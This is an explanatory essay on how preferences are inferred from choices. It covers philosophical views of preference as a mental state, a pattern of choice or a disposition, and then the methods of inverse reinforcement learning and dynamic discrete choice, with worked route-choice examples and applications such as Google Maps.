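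Over longer periods, economists can test whether tastes stay the same if they limit how tastes may change. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) showed in *Prices versus preferences* that, without a limit, changes in a shopper's taste for just one good can explain any finite record in which she buys a different amount of that good each time. They therefore calculate the smallest change in taste that would explain a record. In the fruit example, the amount the shopper is willing to pay for an apple must have fallen by just over $1 between the two weeks. An observer can then ask whether anything happened that would explain such a large fall.

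Adams and colleagues applied the method to tobacco in Britain since 1980, where growing awareness of the health risks gave people an obvious reason to want it less. They found that tastes had shifted further away from tobacco among more educated groups. In their model, a campaign that puts people off smoking works like a tax, since smokers respond as if the price had risen.

*It's complicated* (2026) tests whether preferences are stable between single people and couples. Dutch data gave strong evidence against stability. Russian data from 2012 to 2014 did not (p = 0.138), but prices varied little over those years, so the test had limited power to detect a change.

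Economists can also infer changes in taste that never happened. Chalfant and Alston examined the popular belief that consumers had turned away from red meat for health reasons. They warned that errors from choosing the wrong demand equations can look like a change in taste, so they tested American and Australian data directly against the revealed preference axioms.

Anyone who predicts a choice from past choices has to assume that something stays the same. If a shopper's tastes next week had no connection with her tastes this week, her past purchases would be useless for a forecast. Rothbard wasn't trying to forecast, so he could do without this assumption, but economists advising on a car tax need it.

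A person's goal can stay the same between choices even if their ranking of particular goods changes. Mises described a speculator who goes to the stock exchange with a plan and departs from it as the market moves. An observer who ignored the news might think he was acting inconstantly, but Mises explained that he is "firm in his intention to make profits and to avoid losses". This explanation is sensible, but it attributes to the speculator a goal that lasts through many separate actions, and Mises's strict rule wouldn't let an observer infer such a goal from those actions.

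### An agent that is still learning

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the observed agent acts more or less optimally for a fixed reward function. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) keep the fixed reward function but let the agent start out choosing badly. The agent chooses repeatedly, sees her rewards and improves. A predictor sees her situation and actions, but not her rewards, and has to estimate the reward function. Their example is a film service whose user tries several genres before finding that she likes thrillers best.

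How much the predictor can infer depends on how the user learns. Suppose first that she is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that her average reward approaches what she would have got by choosing the best option every time. The predictor can then do well at finding the best genre by guessing the one she watched last. But it can't reliably learn how much she likes the others. If she watches a thriller every night from the start, she may like only thrillers, or she may like every genre equally. Any guess will be substantially wrong in at least one of these cases, however many nights of thrillers the predictor observes.

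The predictor can infer much more if the user sometimes chooses genres she likes less. In the paper's other model, she picks each genre with a probability proportional to exp(β*R*), where *R* is her current estimate of its reward and β measures how strongly her estimates guide her choices. Her estimates approach the true rewards as she learns. If β is 1 and she settles into watching thrillers on 80% of nights and comedies on 20%, the reward for thrillers is higher by ln(80/20), or about 1.39.

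Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the predictor can use these frequencies to estimate the whole reward function if the viewer learns fast enough. If her total error over *T* nights grows no faster than √*T*, then with high probability the predictor's total error, counted from when she has tried every genre, grows only slightly faster than √*T*, and its average error per night shrinks towards zero. Her early experiments distort the frequencies, but this matters less as the record gets longer. The predictor must know β and must fix the sum of the rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward wouldn't change what she watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this model doesn't capture the limits of human rationality.

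These mathematical results assume that the learner's goal is fixed, so they don't show that a real viewer's goal is fixed. Suppose she watches almost nothing but comedies for a hundred nights and almost nothing but thrillers for the next hundred. If her taste changed halfway through, a predictor that counts all two hundred nights will estimate that she likes the two genres equally, which was never true. If she was instead learning that she preferred thrillers, the estimate is wrong because it gives her early mistakes as much weight as her later choices. More nights of thrillers would correct the estimate in either case, but they wouldn't show which explanation was right. It would help to know whether she had seen many thrillers before the first night. If she had, she probably didn't need a hundred comedies to find out that she liked thrillers better.

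## Mental state, pattern of choice, or disposition

Anyone who asks whether the film viewer's taste changed, or whether she only found out what she liked, assumes that her taste is more than the list of films she watched. Some economists reject this assumption. They use "prefers" to describe a pattern in what people choose, and leave its causes to psychologists. Most philosophers of economics think preferences are mental states that help cause choices. Guala thinks they are dispositions, which need not be mental.

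### Preference as a pattern of choice

The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended the first view against colleagues who wanted to bring psychology and brain research into economics. In a passage Moscati quotes from the published version, they say that someone prefers x to y "if and only if, given the opportunity, the individual would choose x over y". Dietrich and List summarise them as also holding that economists should test theories only against evidence of what people choose, and that two theories are the same if they imply the same choices.

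Gul and Pesendorfer's best argument is that economists and psychologists answer different questions. If an economist predicts how many people will buy a car at a given tax rate, a discovery about buyers' mental states can't contradict her, because she made no claim about those states. A post at Econlib (2006) accepts this point and compares it to rejecting a study of cats as a disproof of a theorem about prime numbers. But it objects that Gul and Pesendorfer, like many Austrian economists, come close to separating the two fields by definition. Cats have no bearing on prime numbers, but anxiety may well affect which cars people buy, and if it does, the economist has a reason to study it.

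Dietrich and List add that a theory can be about more than the evidence for it. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Gul and Pesendorfer's own work also seems to need more than choices. Moscati reports an objection by the economists Ran Spiegler and Andrew Caplin that many models of decision-making, including Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 model of temptation, assume preferences between situations that the decision-maker never gets to choose between. *How mindless is standard economics really?* likewise argues that standard economics has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

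Gul and Pesendorfer openly commit what Rothbard considers the behaviourist error, since their economics leaves out motives. They also differ from Rothbard by defining preference in terms of what a person would choose, not only what he does choose. They can say that the concert-goer preferred the film to an evening at home, provided he would have chosen the film if those had been his only options. Their pattern of choice therefore includes choices that nobody ever makes, which no record of behaviour contains.

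Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends a milder version. She accepts that people have desires that explain what they do, but denies that the preferences in an economist's model are among these desires. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both drinks were in the house on both days. Her flatmate has a good explanation, which is that Thoma likes the taste of coffee better but had an important meeting on the second day and wanted to stay calm.

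As with Sen's guest and the apples, no strict ranking of the drinks alone fits both mornings. To turn his explanation into a ranking, the flatmate has to rank more detailed options, such as coffee on the morning of a meeting. To cover other mornings, he may also have to specify whether the milk is running out and whether she is late.

If preferences are mental states, a coffee drinker must have an attitude to each detailed option, such as drinking coffee before a meeting, and Thoma thinks people rarely do. On an ordinary morning she drinks coffee because she likes it, without thinking about what she would do before a meeting. Her simple desires for a certain taste and for calm explain her choices, and the detailed ranking only summarises those choices. An economist can give such a summary whether people act from habit, on impulse or after long thought. Researchers have also applied the same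 theory to rats and pigeons.

Thoma doesn't make the behaviourist error Rothbard describes, because she accepts that the drinker has motives and only leaves them out of the economist's model. Moscati agrees that ignoring the psychology behind choices has benefits, but complains that she doesn't discuss the drawbacks. Thoma concedes in a footnote that economists may want to examine that psychology when people systematically violate the theory.

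### Preference as a mental state

Dietrich and List argue that preferences are as real as the unobserved entities of physics. The standard theory of particle physics could not be true unless the Higgs boson existed, so physicists who accepted the theory had reason to believe in the particle before anyone detected it. Dietrich and List think scientists normally accept the existence of whatever their best theories require, unless they have reason to doubt the theories themselves. The best theories of economic choice require something that ranks an agent's options and moves her to act. Economists should therefore accept, at least provisionally, that preferences exist.

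Dietrich and List call these preferences mental because of the role they play. According to functionalism, a state is a preference if it motivates actions in the right way, whatever it is made of. This allows them to believe in preferences without reducing economics to neuroscience. Suppose a cat comes into the kitchen while its owner is preparing food. One could try to explain this by tracing the signals from its nose through its brain to its legs, or by saying that it wants to eat and believes there is food in the kitchen. If the smell of food then comes from the living room, the second explanation is easy to adjust, but the first would have to be worked out again in impossible detail. The cat's brain produces everything it does, but a description of the brain isn't necessarily the best explanation. Dietrich and List think Gul and Pesendorfer had a reasonable case for a "brainless economics"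 but mistook it for a reason to leave out mental states as well.

Moscati objects that this argument makes preferences real by fiat. The argument also assumes that the best theory of choice includes preferences, and some respectable theories don't. Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer explained many decisions with simple rules. A shopper might take the first cereal she sees that costs less than three dollars, without ranking the cereals. Dietrich and List could reply that their conclusion is only provisional and that these theories are still controversial. But then the case for preferences is only as strong as the case for favouring theories that contain them, and it may hold for only some decisions.

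Whether Dietrich and List are psychologising depends on how literally they take the models. They identify mental states by their role in motivating action, so these states aren't separate from action. But economists' models usually give everyone a complete ranking, and inferring from this that the man at the concert has one would be the mistake Rothbard described. Dietrich and List don't have to make that inference, because they say that a model can simplify a mental state, just as a physical theory simplifies a planet.

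Hausman identifies preference with a more specific mental state, a total comparative evaluation, which is a judgement that one option is better than another once the agent has considered everything she thinks relevant. Suppose a man enjoys films more than concerts but has promised to go to a concert with his sister. On this definition he prefers the concert, because his enjoyment of films is only one of the considerations he weighs. This explains why preferences are a better guide to choice than likings. As Beck points out, it even becomes almost true by definition that people with correct beliefs choose what they prefer.

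The philosopher Erik Angner objected that economists show little sign of meaning anything as demanding as Hausman's definition, and seem to treat preferences as simple desires. Thoma quotes Hausman's own remark that having a complete set of such evaluations would be a "remarkable intellectual achievement". But a person could make these evaluations one at a time, as choices come up, much as in Rothbard's account of someone buying a shirt. Hausman's definition leads to psychologising only if an economist assumes that the shopper has already compared every pair of things in the shop.

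### Beck's reply to the defenders of revealed preference

Beck divides the recent defences of the pattern-of-choice view into three strategies and rejects them all. One is to argue that the view has advantages its rivals lack. Thoma, for example, argues that it applies to agents with very different psychologies. Beck answers that functionalism does too, since it also leaves open what mechanism underlies a preference. He would say that the drinker's preference is the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on ordinary mornings and tea before meetings, and that she need not be aware of all of it.

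He also argues that a claim about this mechanism has more content than a summary of choices. Suppose someone has watched the drinker only on ordinary mornings and gives her a utility function that always puts coffee above tea. The function fits her choices so far but misdescribes what produces them, because a meeting would change her choice. This is a good argument against anyone who equates preferences with the choices people have made. It is weaker against Gul and Pesendorfer, who count the choices she would make and so can also say that the function is wrong, although they can't say what about her makes it wrong.

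The second strategy deals with the problem that choices depend on beliefs. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2021) does this by describing options as the agent sees them, as in the case of Sam and the wasabi. Beck again replies that this brings the agent's motives back under another name.

The remaining strategy concerns whether preferences cause choices. If preferring coffee just is choosing it, the preference can't cause the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that revealed preference theorists should instead hold that theories explain by unifying what they describe. Little said something similar in 1949, that a map of England explains the terrain even though the map-maker drew it using only the terrain. Thoma calls this a thin kind of explanation. It shows how one choice fits with the others, but not why the pattern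 exists.

Beck concentrates on a bolder answer, that one choice can cause another. On a popular account of causation, one thing causes another if changing only the first would change the second. Economists usually assume that someone who prefers coffee to tea will also prefer a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. To test whether her choice of coffee causes her choice of the coin toss for coffee, we would have to change the first choice alone, perhaps by jogging her arm so that she picks up the tea. She would still choose the coin toss for coffee, because whatever made her want coffee would still be there. To change both choices, we would have to change that underlying cause.

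A behaviourist might rightly object that someone whose arm has been jogged didn't choose the tea. But her hand still closed on the cup, so he has to appeal to something besides her movements to explain why it wasn't a choice. He could also say that nobody can change a choice without changing what underlies it. Beck then asks how the behaviourist's view differs from functionalism.

### Preference as a disposition

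Guala agrees that preferences aren't choices but doubts that they are always mental. Calling salt soluble means that it will dissolve if someone puts it in water, and a cook can use this fact without having studied chemistry. Guala thinks a preference is likewise a disposition to choose one thing over another in certain circumstances, given certain beliefs.

Different causes can produce the same disposition. Suppose Tony was once sick after eating pepperoni pizza and has refused it three times since. The first time, the thought of it nauseated him. The second time, he felt fine but remembered being sick and decided against it. The third time, he refused out of habit. Guala says that Tony had the same preference all three times.

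His more surprising example compares a person with a committee. A buyer is choosing among three cars and a university committee is choosing among three candidates. Call the options A, B and C in each case:

| Order, from best to worst | Car buyer | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Comfort | First member |
| C, A, B | Speed | Second member |
| B, C, A | Price | Third member |

A car buyer compares two cars at a time and picks the one that is better in more respects. A university committee votes on two candidates at a time. In both cases A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. The buyer's preferences form a cycle because she saves effort by not weighing comfort against speed and price. The committee's do so because of the voting rule, even though each member's ranking is transitive. Presenting the cars differently might help the buyer avoid the cycle, but the committee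 needs a new rule. Guala concludes that psychology explains the buyer's preferences but not the committee's.

Salt has dispositions but no preferences, so Guala needs some way to tell which dispositions count as preferences. He looks at whether behaviour changes systematically with incentives. Hermit crabs that receive electric shocks, for instance, are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one. By contrast, if a man takes cocaine regardless of incentives, Guala doesn't think a theory of choice can explain his habit.

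This test rules out salt, but it doesn't establish a motive. A heater on a timer that switches it off when electricity is expensive also responds to costs. An observer who said only that the heater preferred cheap electricity would be making Rothbard's behaviourist error, because "preference" would mean only a pattern in what the heater does. Guala avoids this error when he describes Tony remembering that he was sick and deciding not to eat the pizza. But his definition of a preference doesn't require any such thinking, so an observer who uses it still has to find out whether the behaviour is motivated.

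### Dispositions that are never exercised

A vase can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. It is fragile because of how its glass is put together, not because of an extra object hidden inside.

The man at the concert can have preferred the film to staying at home in the same sense. Given his tastes, his memories and his reluctance to sit at home that evening, he would have gone to the film if the concert had sold out. He needn't have had a ranking of the three options in his mind. His preference scale, as economists call it, is then a summary of many dispositions, some of which may be missing or may conflict. So undemonstrated preferences, whose existence Megger's strong thesis rules out, don't require an inner scale that exists apart from action. This argument doesn't refute his weak thesis, because a disposition can exist without anyone having evidence of it.

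Guala admits that dispositions leave some questions open. In a joke by Molière, a doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a power to put people to sleep. Saying that the man would have gone to the film because he was disposed to go explains little more. The cause also matters for prediction. Suppose Tony learns that a bad salad, not the pizza, made him ill. He will probably start eating pizza again if he was avoiding it because he remembered being sick, but he may not if the thought of pepperoni still turns his stomach. An observer who knew only that Tony always refuses pizza couldn't predict which would happen.

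Defining a preference by what someone would choose can also credit people with preferences they have not yet formed. A diner who has never heard of two dishes will pick one after reading the menu. It was true yesterday that he would pick it, but he had no preference between them then, because he formed it while reading. We should say that he already had a preference only if he would have chosen because of an attitude he already had. Gul and Pesendorfer's definition has the same problem. An observer who offers someone a choice to discover her ranking may sometimes cause her to form one.

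### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered another way to treat preferences as real without looking for them inside the head. An observer takes the "intentional stance" when she predicts what something will do by asking what it would be rational to do, given its beliefs and desires. Dietrich and List's explanation of the cat is an example, and they cite Dennett's 1987 book in support of explaining behaviour at this level. Dennett went further and held that to have beliefs and desires is simply to be something whose behaviour this method predicts reliably and in detail.

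This explains why Galileo's ball has no wants. Mechanics already predicts its path more precisely than we could by crediting it with a wish. Nobody can use physics to predict what the cat will do, and anyone who refused to say that it wants food would miss a real pattern in its behaviour.

Dennett's view resembles Mises's claim that a scale of value is only a tool for interpreting action. But Mises's scale fits whatever a person does, whereas Dennett's observer makes predictions that can be wrong. If she says that the cat wants food and it walks past a full bowl, she has to reconsider what it wants.

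One might object that successful prediction is only evidence of what someone wants. A theatregoer can predict much of what the actor playing Othello will do by supposing that he is jealous, but the actor isn't jealous. Dennett can answer that these predictions fail when the play ends, or when somebody shouts "Fire!" He has more trouble when two sets of beliefs and desires predict equally well. He accepted that there may then be no further fact about which is correct. That is hard to believe of the two husbands who make the same bets on an operation, since one expects his wife to live and the other expects his to die. Dennett would at least count everything they do as evidence, including what they tell their friends, not just their bets.

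He doesn't psychologise, because he thinks a person's preference scale doesn't exist apart from what that person does and would do. He also doesn't treat action as mere movement, because the observer can't make predictions without assuming that the agent has aims.

### Where the dispute affects the evidence

The dispute between Guala and the functionalists over human preferences is mostly about words. Both sides think that preferences help to explain choices, that they work together with beliefs and that many different mechanisms can produce them. Dietrich and List call such a state mental because of its role. Guala wants to reserve the word for what psychologists study, and doubts that one science will ever explain the preferences of people, crabs and committees. He says the dispute is only partly terminological, because behavioural economists want more psychology in economics and their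 opponents want less. But an economist can find out how much psychology she needs by seeing whether it improves her explanations, without first deciding whether a committee has a mind.

Gul and Pesendorfer's rule about evidence limits what an economist can predict. In another of Guala's examples, neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony believes that nobody else will give, and he is sorry that there will be no fair. Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't give even if everyone else did. An economist who takes Tony's regret into account can predict that he, unlike Vince, might give if he saw his neighbours giving. Under the rule, she would have to wait until the neighbours gave and see what the two men did.

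Dietrich and List point out that the rule of using only data on choices is separate from any view about what preferences are. An economist can believe that preferences are mental states and still follow the rule. An economist can also believe that preferences are patterns of choice and use other evidence, though Gul and Pesendorfer don't allow this. If Tony's preference is a pattern in what he would choose, his regret can still be a sign of that pattern, just as dark clouds are a sign of rain. Beck objects that a behaviourist can't plainly explain why regret is relevant. The behaviourist could cite people who regretted the lack of a fair and later gave money to one, but would need records of such people first. Someone who thinks that Tony wants a fair can see at once why he regrets not having one.

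Evidence other than the choice itself matters most when someone has a reason to hide what he wants. In an example from *Private and Public Preferences* (1990), a man joins a riot against the government. He has shown that he would rather join than stay out, but he may not want a new government and may only think that staying out is dangerous. Asking him what he wants could settle the matter, but probably only if the other rioters can't hear his answer.

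## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

Often an observer can't ask people what they want and has only a long record of what they did. Inverse reinforcement learning and an older method from economics, dynamic discrete choice, both work from such records. Dynamic discrete choice deals with series of choices in which each choice affects the later options. With either method, the researcher assumes a precise rule for how an agent's rewards lead to his actions, then looks for rewards that would have made the recorded actions likely.

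### States, actions and rewards

Both methods describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The states are the situations he can be in, and the actions are the things he can do in each. Transition probabilities give the chance that an action in one state leads to each of the others. The remaining parts are the reward function and a discount factor, which determines how much less a reward counts for each step he has to wait. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

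"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Each state must therefore include everything that matters to the agent's next decision. If a driver hurries when he is late, "at the junction and late" must be a different state from "at the junction and on time".

Suppose a man drives to work every morning. He can take a lane to the village and then the road from there to work, or a slip road to the bypass and then the bypass to work. The rewards are negative because driving takes time and effort. The drive is short, so we can set the discount factor to 1. The lane has a reward of −2 and the road from the village to work another −2, for a total of −4. The slip road has a reward of −1 and the bypass −2, for a total of −3.

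An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what the agent can expect afterwards. When the man leaves home, the slip road has a value of −3 and the lane a value of −4.

### The softmax rule

If the man always took the action with the highest value, he would use the bypass every day. Real records are rarely so regular, so researchers usually assume that better actions are only more probable. The most common version of this assumption is the softmax rule, under which the probability of action *a* is

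π(*a*) = exp(β*Q*(*a*)) / [the sum of exp(β*Q*(*b*)) over all available actions *b*]

where *Q*(*a*) is the value of the action and β measures how strongly values guide his choices. The film viewer who was learning her own tastes followed the same rule, but here the values include later rewards.

For two actions *a* and *b*, the sum at the bottom is the same, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other. Taking logarithms then gives

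ln[π(*a*)/π(*b*)] = β[*Q*(*a*) − *Q*(*b*)]

Suppose the man takes the bypass on 73% of mornings and drives through the village on 27%. The ratio is 2.7, and its natural logarithm is about 1. If β, the sensitivity of his choices to value, is 1, the bypass is worth about 1 more to him than the village. If β is 2, the same choices imply a difference of about 0.5.

Economists derive the softmax rule by assuming that the man has reasons the observer can't see. On some mornings he has a parcel to post in the village, and on others he wants to avoid its traffic lights. He always takes the route that is best for him that day, but his choices look random to an observer who doesn't know his reasons. If these reasons change each route's value by an amount drawn independently from the same Gumbel distribution, his choices follow the softmax rule exactly.

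Machine-learning researchers derive the same rule by giving the man a bonus for varying his choices, measured by the entropy of his policy. With β at 1, moving a little probability from the village to the bypass gains him *Q*(bypass) − *Q*(village) in value and loses him ln π(bypass) − ln π(village) in entropy, per unit of probability moved. At his best mix of routes, the gain and the loss must be equal, because otherwise he could do better by moving probability one way or the other. This equality gives the softmax rule.

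Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models give the same values and the same policy, so no record of states and actions can distinguish them. But in one model the man has a good reason for every trip through the village, and in the other he likes variety for its own sake. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why anyone should care about the entropy of his own policy. The man may also simply make mistakes, which the same formula can describe.

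### Searching for the reward

An observer who knows the roads but not the man's rewards has to infer the rewards from his recorded choices. She chooses some features of each stretch of road, such as minutes, hills and tolls, and guesses how much weight he gives to each. From these weights she calculates a reward for every stretch, then computes the values of his actions, starting at the destination and working back. She uses the softmax rule to turn the values into probabilities. She then checks how probable the recorded choices are under her guesses, and adjusts the weights until no change makes the record more probable.

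If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the observer can tell from the record which way to change each weight. If the man spends an average of six minutes per trip on hills and the current weights predict nine, she lowers the weight on hills. At the best fit, the predicted average of every feature equals the recorded average. She also assumes that his rewards stayed the same, because she treats all the mornings as evidence about one set of weights.

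### What the choices leave open

Even if the softmax rule is exactly right and the record never ends, the observer can't learn the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers often set β to 1, which only fixes the unit in which rewards are measured.

Adding a constant to every reward can also leave behaviour unchanged. Both of the man's routes have two stretches, so adding 5 to each stretch adds 10 to both totals. If one route had three stretches, it would gain 15 and become more attractive, so whether the constant affects behaviour depends on the problem. In the standard model the agent acts forever and receives the constant equally often under every course of action, so the constant never affects which is best.

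A less obvious change is potential shaping, which shifts reward from one part of a journey to another:

| Stretch | Original reward | Shifted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lane from home to village | −2 | 1 |
| Village to work | −2 | −5 |
| Slip road from home to bypass | −1 | −1 |
| Bypass to work | −2 | −2 |
| Total through the village | −4 | −4 |
| Total by the bypass | −3 | −3 |

The shifted column gives the village a "potential" of 3. The stretch into the village gains 3 and the stretch out of it loses 3, so the total for the journey stays the same. In general, the observer can pick any number *h* for each state. She then takes each reward, adds the expected *h* of the next state multiplied by the discount factor, and subtracts the *h* of the present state.

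Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that potential shaping never changes which policy is best, and neither does multiplying all the rewards by a positive number. Any other change may make a different policy best, unless we assume more about the decision problem. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows that potential shaping remains the only safe addition to a reward even when we know certain things about the transitions.

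With the original rewards, the man dislikes the lane as much as the road out of the village, while with the shifted ones he enjoys reaching the village and hates leaving it. His drives to work can't show which is right, because he chooses only between whole journeys. A choice between ending up in the village and staying at home would show the difference, but he doesn't have that choice on a working day.

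The observer can even write down a reward without searching for one. She gives each action the logarithm of its observed probability, so the slip road gets ln 0.73, or −0.31, and the lane gets ln 0.27, or −1.31. The later stretches get 0, because he has only one way to go. The rewards for the slip road and the lane differ by 1, so they reproduce his choices exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this works in general. Every reward that fits is a shaped version of this one, so an observer who puts no restrictions on the reward learns nothing from the fit beyond the policy she started with.

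### Reward, belief and patience

So far the observer has known where each road leads and how much the man discounts the future. Usually she would have to infer these too. Consider someone deciding whether to replace worn tyres, at a cost of 1 now, to avoid a crash next year. He may rate the crash as a loss of 20, put its chance at 5% and have a discount factor of 0.9. He would value the crash the same today if he kept that discount factor but rated the loss at 10 and the chance at 10%, or if he rated the loss at 20 and the chance at 10% but had a discount factor of 0.45. In each case the crash counts as a loss of 0.9 today, so he is equally likely to put off buying the tyres. An observer who sees him delay can't tell whether he minds crashes less, expects them less or cares less about next year.

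Rawat and Rust count unknowns to show that the problem is general. With ten states and three actions in each, a policy contains 20 independent probabilities, because the three in each state must add up to 1. These 20 numbers can't determine the 301 unknowns, which are 30 numbers for the reward function, 270 for the transition beliefs, and one for the discount factor.

Economists usually reduce the unknowns by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about transitions match the actual frequencies. They often also fix the discount factor in advance. Even then, behaviour leaves one reward in each state undetermined, so they assume that they know the reward of one action there. In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers assumed that quitting the story has a reward of zero and that nothing further happens afterwards. They could then work out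 the rewards of reading on, and separate a reader's enjoyment of the current episode from her hopes for the next.

Sometimes researchers know the reward and can infer the beliefs instead. A professional tennis player presumably wants to win the game, so a study of serving set the reward at 1 for winning and 0 for losing. It then inferred the players' beliefs about their chances from the directions of their serves, after placing some restrictions on the form those beliefs could take.

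Engineers more often restrict the form of the reward. They may make it a weighted sum of a few features, or let it depend on where the agent is but not on what he does there. Some early methods instead picked the reward under which the observed policy beat every alternative by the widest margin. These choices help a program reach a single answer, but none of them is evidence that the answer is right. Rawat and Rust point out that even methods that learn from recorded transitions, without writing down any probabilities, make an assumption about the agent's beliefs, namely that he has rational expectations.

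New evidence can replace some of these assumptions. An experimenter who observes the same agent in two environments whose transitions differ enough can determine the rewards up to a constant. But the agent has to know how the second environment works, and his rewards have to stay the same there.

### Which predictions survive a wrong restriction

A wrong restriction needn't spoil the fit. Suppose the man's true rewards are the original ones, but the observer has settled on the shifted ones. Both explain his present choices equally well. Here is how often he would take the slip road after three changes, and how often she would expect him to:

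| Change | What he does | What she predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A toll on the bypass costs him 1 | 50% | 50% |
| A new surface halves the cost of driving from the village to work | 50% | 18% |
| The council reroutes the lane so that it comes out on the bypass | 73% | 12% |

She is right about the toll because it lowers both versions of the bypass total by the same amount. To convert the toll into units of reward, though, she needs evidence of how he trades money against time. The new surface saves him 1, but in her version it saves 2.5, which is half of 5. After the council moves the lane, she still credits it with the 3 points that belonged to reaching the village, although it no longer goes there. If she had recorded those points as a reward for arriving in the village, they would have disappeared when the lane moved. But she can't tell from his choices whether they belong to the lane or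 to the village.

In *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) work out which predictions are the same for every reward function that fits the data. The choice among these functions doesn't affect predictions of behaviour when a policy adds a known amount to the rewards, and usually doesn't when a policy removes an option. It generally does affect them when a policy changes rewards by a percentage, changes where actions lead, or gives one group of people another group's rewards. Assuming a particular mathematical form for the reward function can make some of these predictions reliable, if the form is correct.

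Their first example is a firm that can enter or leave a market. Economists seldom know the firm's fixed costs, its entry costs and the resale value of its assets, so they often set one of these to zero. If they wrongly set fixed costs to zero, the business looks more profitable than it is. The model then needs high entry costs to explain why more firms don't enter, and high resale values to explain why firms leave. It still fits the observed behaviour perfectly. But because it overstates entry costs, it also greatly overstates the value of a subsidy that pays a percentage of them, and predicts that firms will enter and leave repeatedly to collect it.

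Kalouptsidi and colleagues' second example concerns American landowners who decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero. They used land prices to test this restriction and rejected it. The restricted and corrected models predicted the same amount of planted land after a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted changes in opposite directions after a rise in the cost of replanting, similar to a tax on fertiliser.

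Economists often call such a restriction a harmless normalisation, like choosing where to put zero on a thermometer. *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality* (2026) gives a test of whether it is harmless. If a prediction changes when the economist swaps one reward function for another that fits the data equally well, the data haven't identified the prediction, however precise the estimate looks. A prediction that passes the test can still be uncertain for other reasons.

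### Copying actions or inferring goals

Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* with two uses in mind. These were teaching a machine a skill and finding out what reward a person or animal is pursuing, and only the second requires the true reward.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a program can perform almost as well as an expert, by the expert's own standard, even if it never recovers the expert's reward function. This is possible when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as travel time and tolls. If the program's trips average the same time and tolls as the expert's, they earn the same average reward, whatever weights the expert puts on time and money.

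In familiar situations, imitation learning may predict behaviour better than inferring a goal does. Imitation doesn't rely on assumptions about how rewards lead to actions, so errors in those assumptions can't distort its predictions. It also reproduces habits that serve no purpose, which goal inference may wrongly omit.

Copying can work poorly on long tasks, because a small error can put the imitator in a position that no recorded driver was ever in, where it has no example to copy and is likely to make another error. Its total loss can therefore grow with the square of the task's length, so a trip ten times as long may produce a hundred times the loss.

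An inferred reward function is most useful when an agent's goal stays the same but it has to reach that goal in a different way. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. A robot trained by imitation failed completely, while one that could retrain using an inferred reward learned a new crawling gait. Rawat and Rust also cite studies in which economists estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treated group's behaviour would change.

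These successes depend on separating the reward from the conditions in which people earned it. If a program learns rewards from city driving and some of them reflect how city traffic moves, a car that uses those rewards may drive badly in the country. Rawat and Rust warn that it can fail in the same way as a car that only copies human drivers.

Google Maps shows both what an inferred reward is good for and how hard it is to interpret. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) counted a recommended route as correct only if it exactly matched the one the traveller took. For car journeys worldwide, using an inferred reward raised the share of matches to about 50%, from about 43% for a method that picked the fastest route after adding hand-set penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The 16 to 24% improvement that Rawat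 and Rust report is relative to that method, with 16% for cars and 24% for mopeds and other two-wheelers.

Here, learning a reward had a practical advantage over copying drivers' choices. Which way a driver turns at a junction depends on his destination, so a copied policy needs different probabilities for each one. A single set of rewards for roads works for every destination, because a route-finding program can use it to search for the best path to any of them.

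But the study only tested whether the rewards predicted other trips from the same two weeks, on the same roads. The trips also came from people who were using the app to navigate, so some of them may have taken a route because the app suggested it. The study didn't test whether the rewards would predict how drivers respond to a changed toll or a closed road. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, find that evidence from actual interventions is still limited in transport research generally. They add that even the right reward wouldn't be enough to forecast the effects of a large change. If thousands of drivers avoid a toll by using the same side road, they slow each other down, so the forecaster has to model the congestion as well.

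### Where the two errors would enter

None of these researchers uses Rothbard's terms, but both of the errors he named have counterparts in this work. An observer psychologises if she mistakes the reward she has fitted for something she has found in the agent. From the shifted rewards, she would conclude that the man loves getting to the village, when his choices show only that he tends to prefer one whole journey to another.

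The Google Maps study gives a real example from Nottingham, where the map wrongly listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the program fitted their behaviour by putting a large positive reward on the stretch with the gate. This was a sensible correction, and it improved the recommendations. But it would be a mistake to interpret the reward as a preference and conclude that drivers enjoy passing the gate. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards won't reflect what users prefer.

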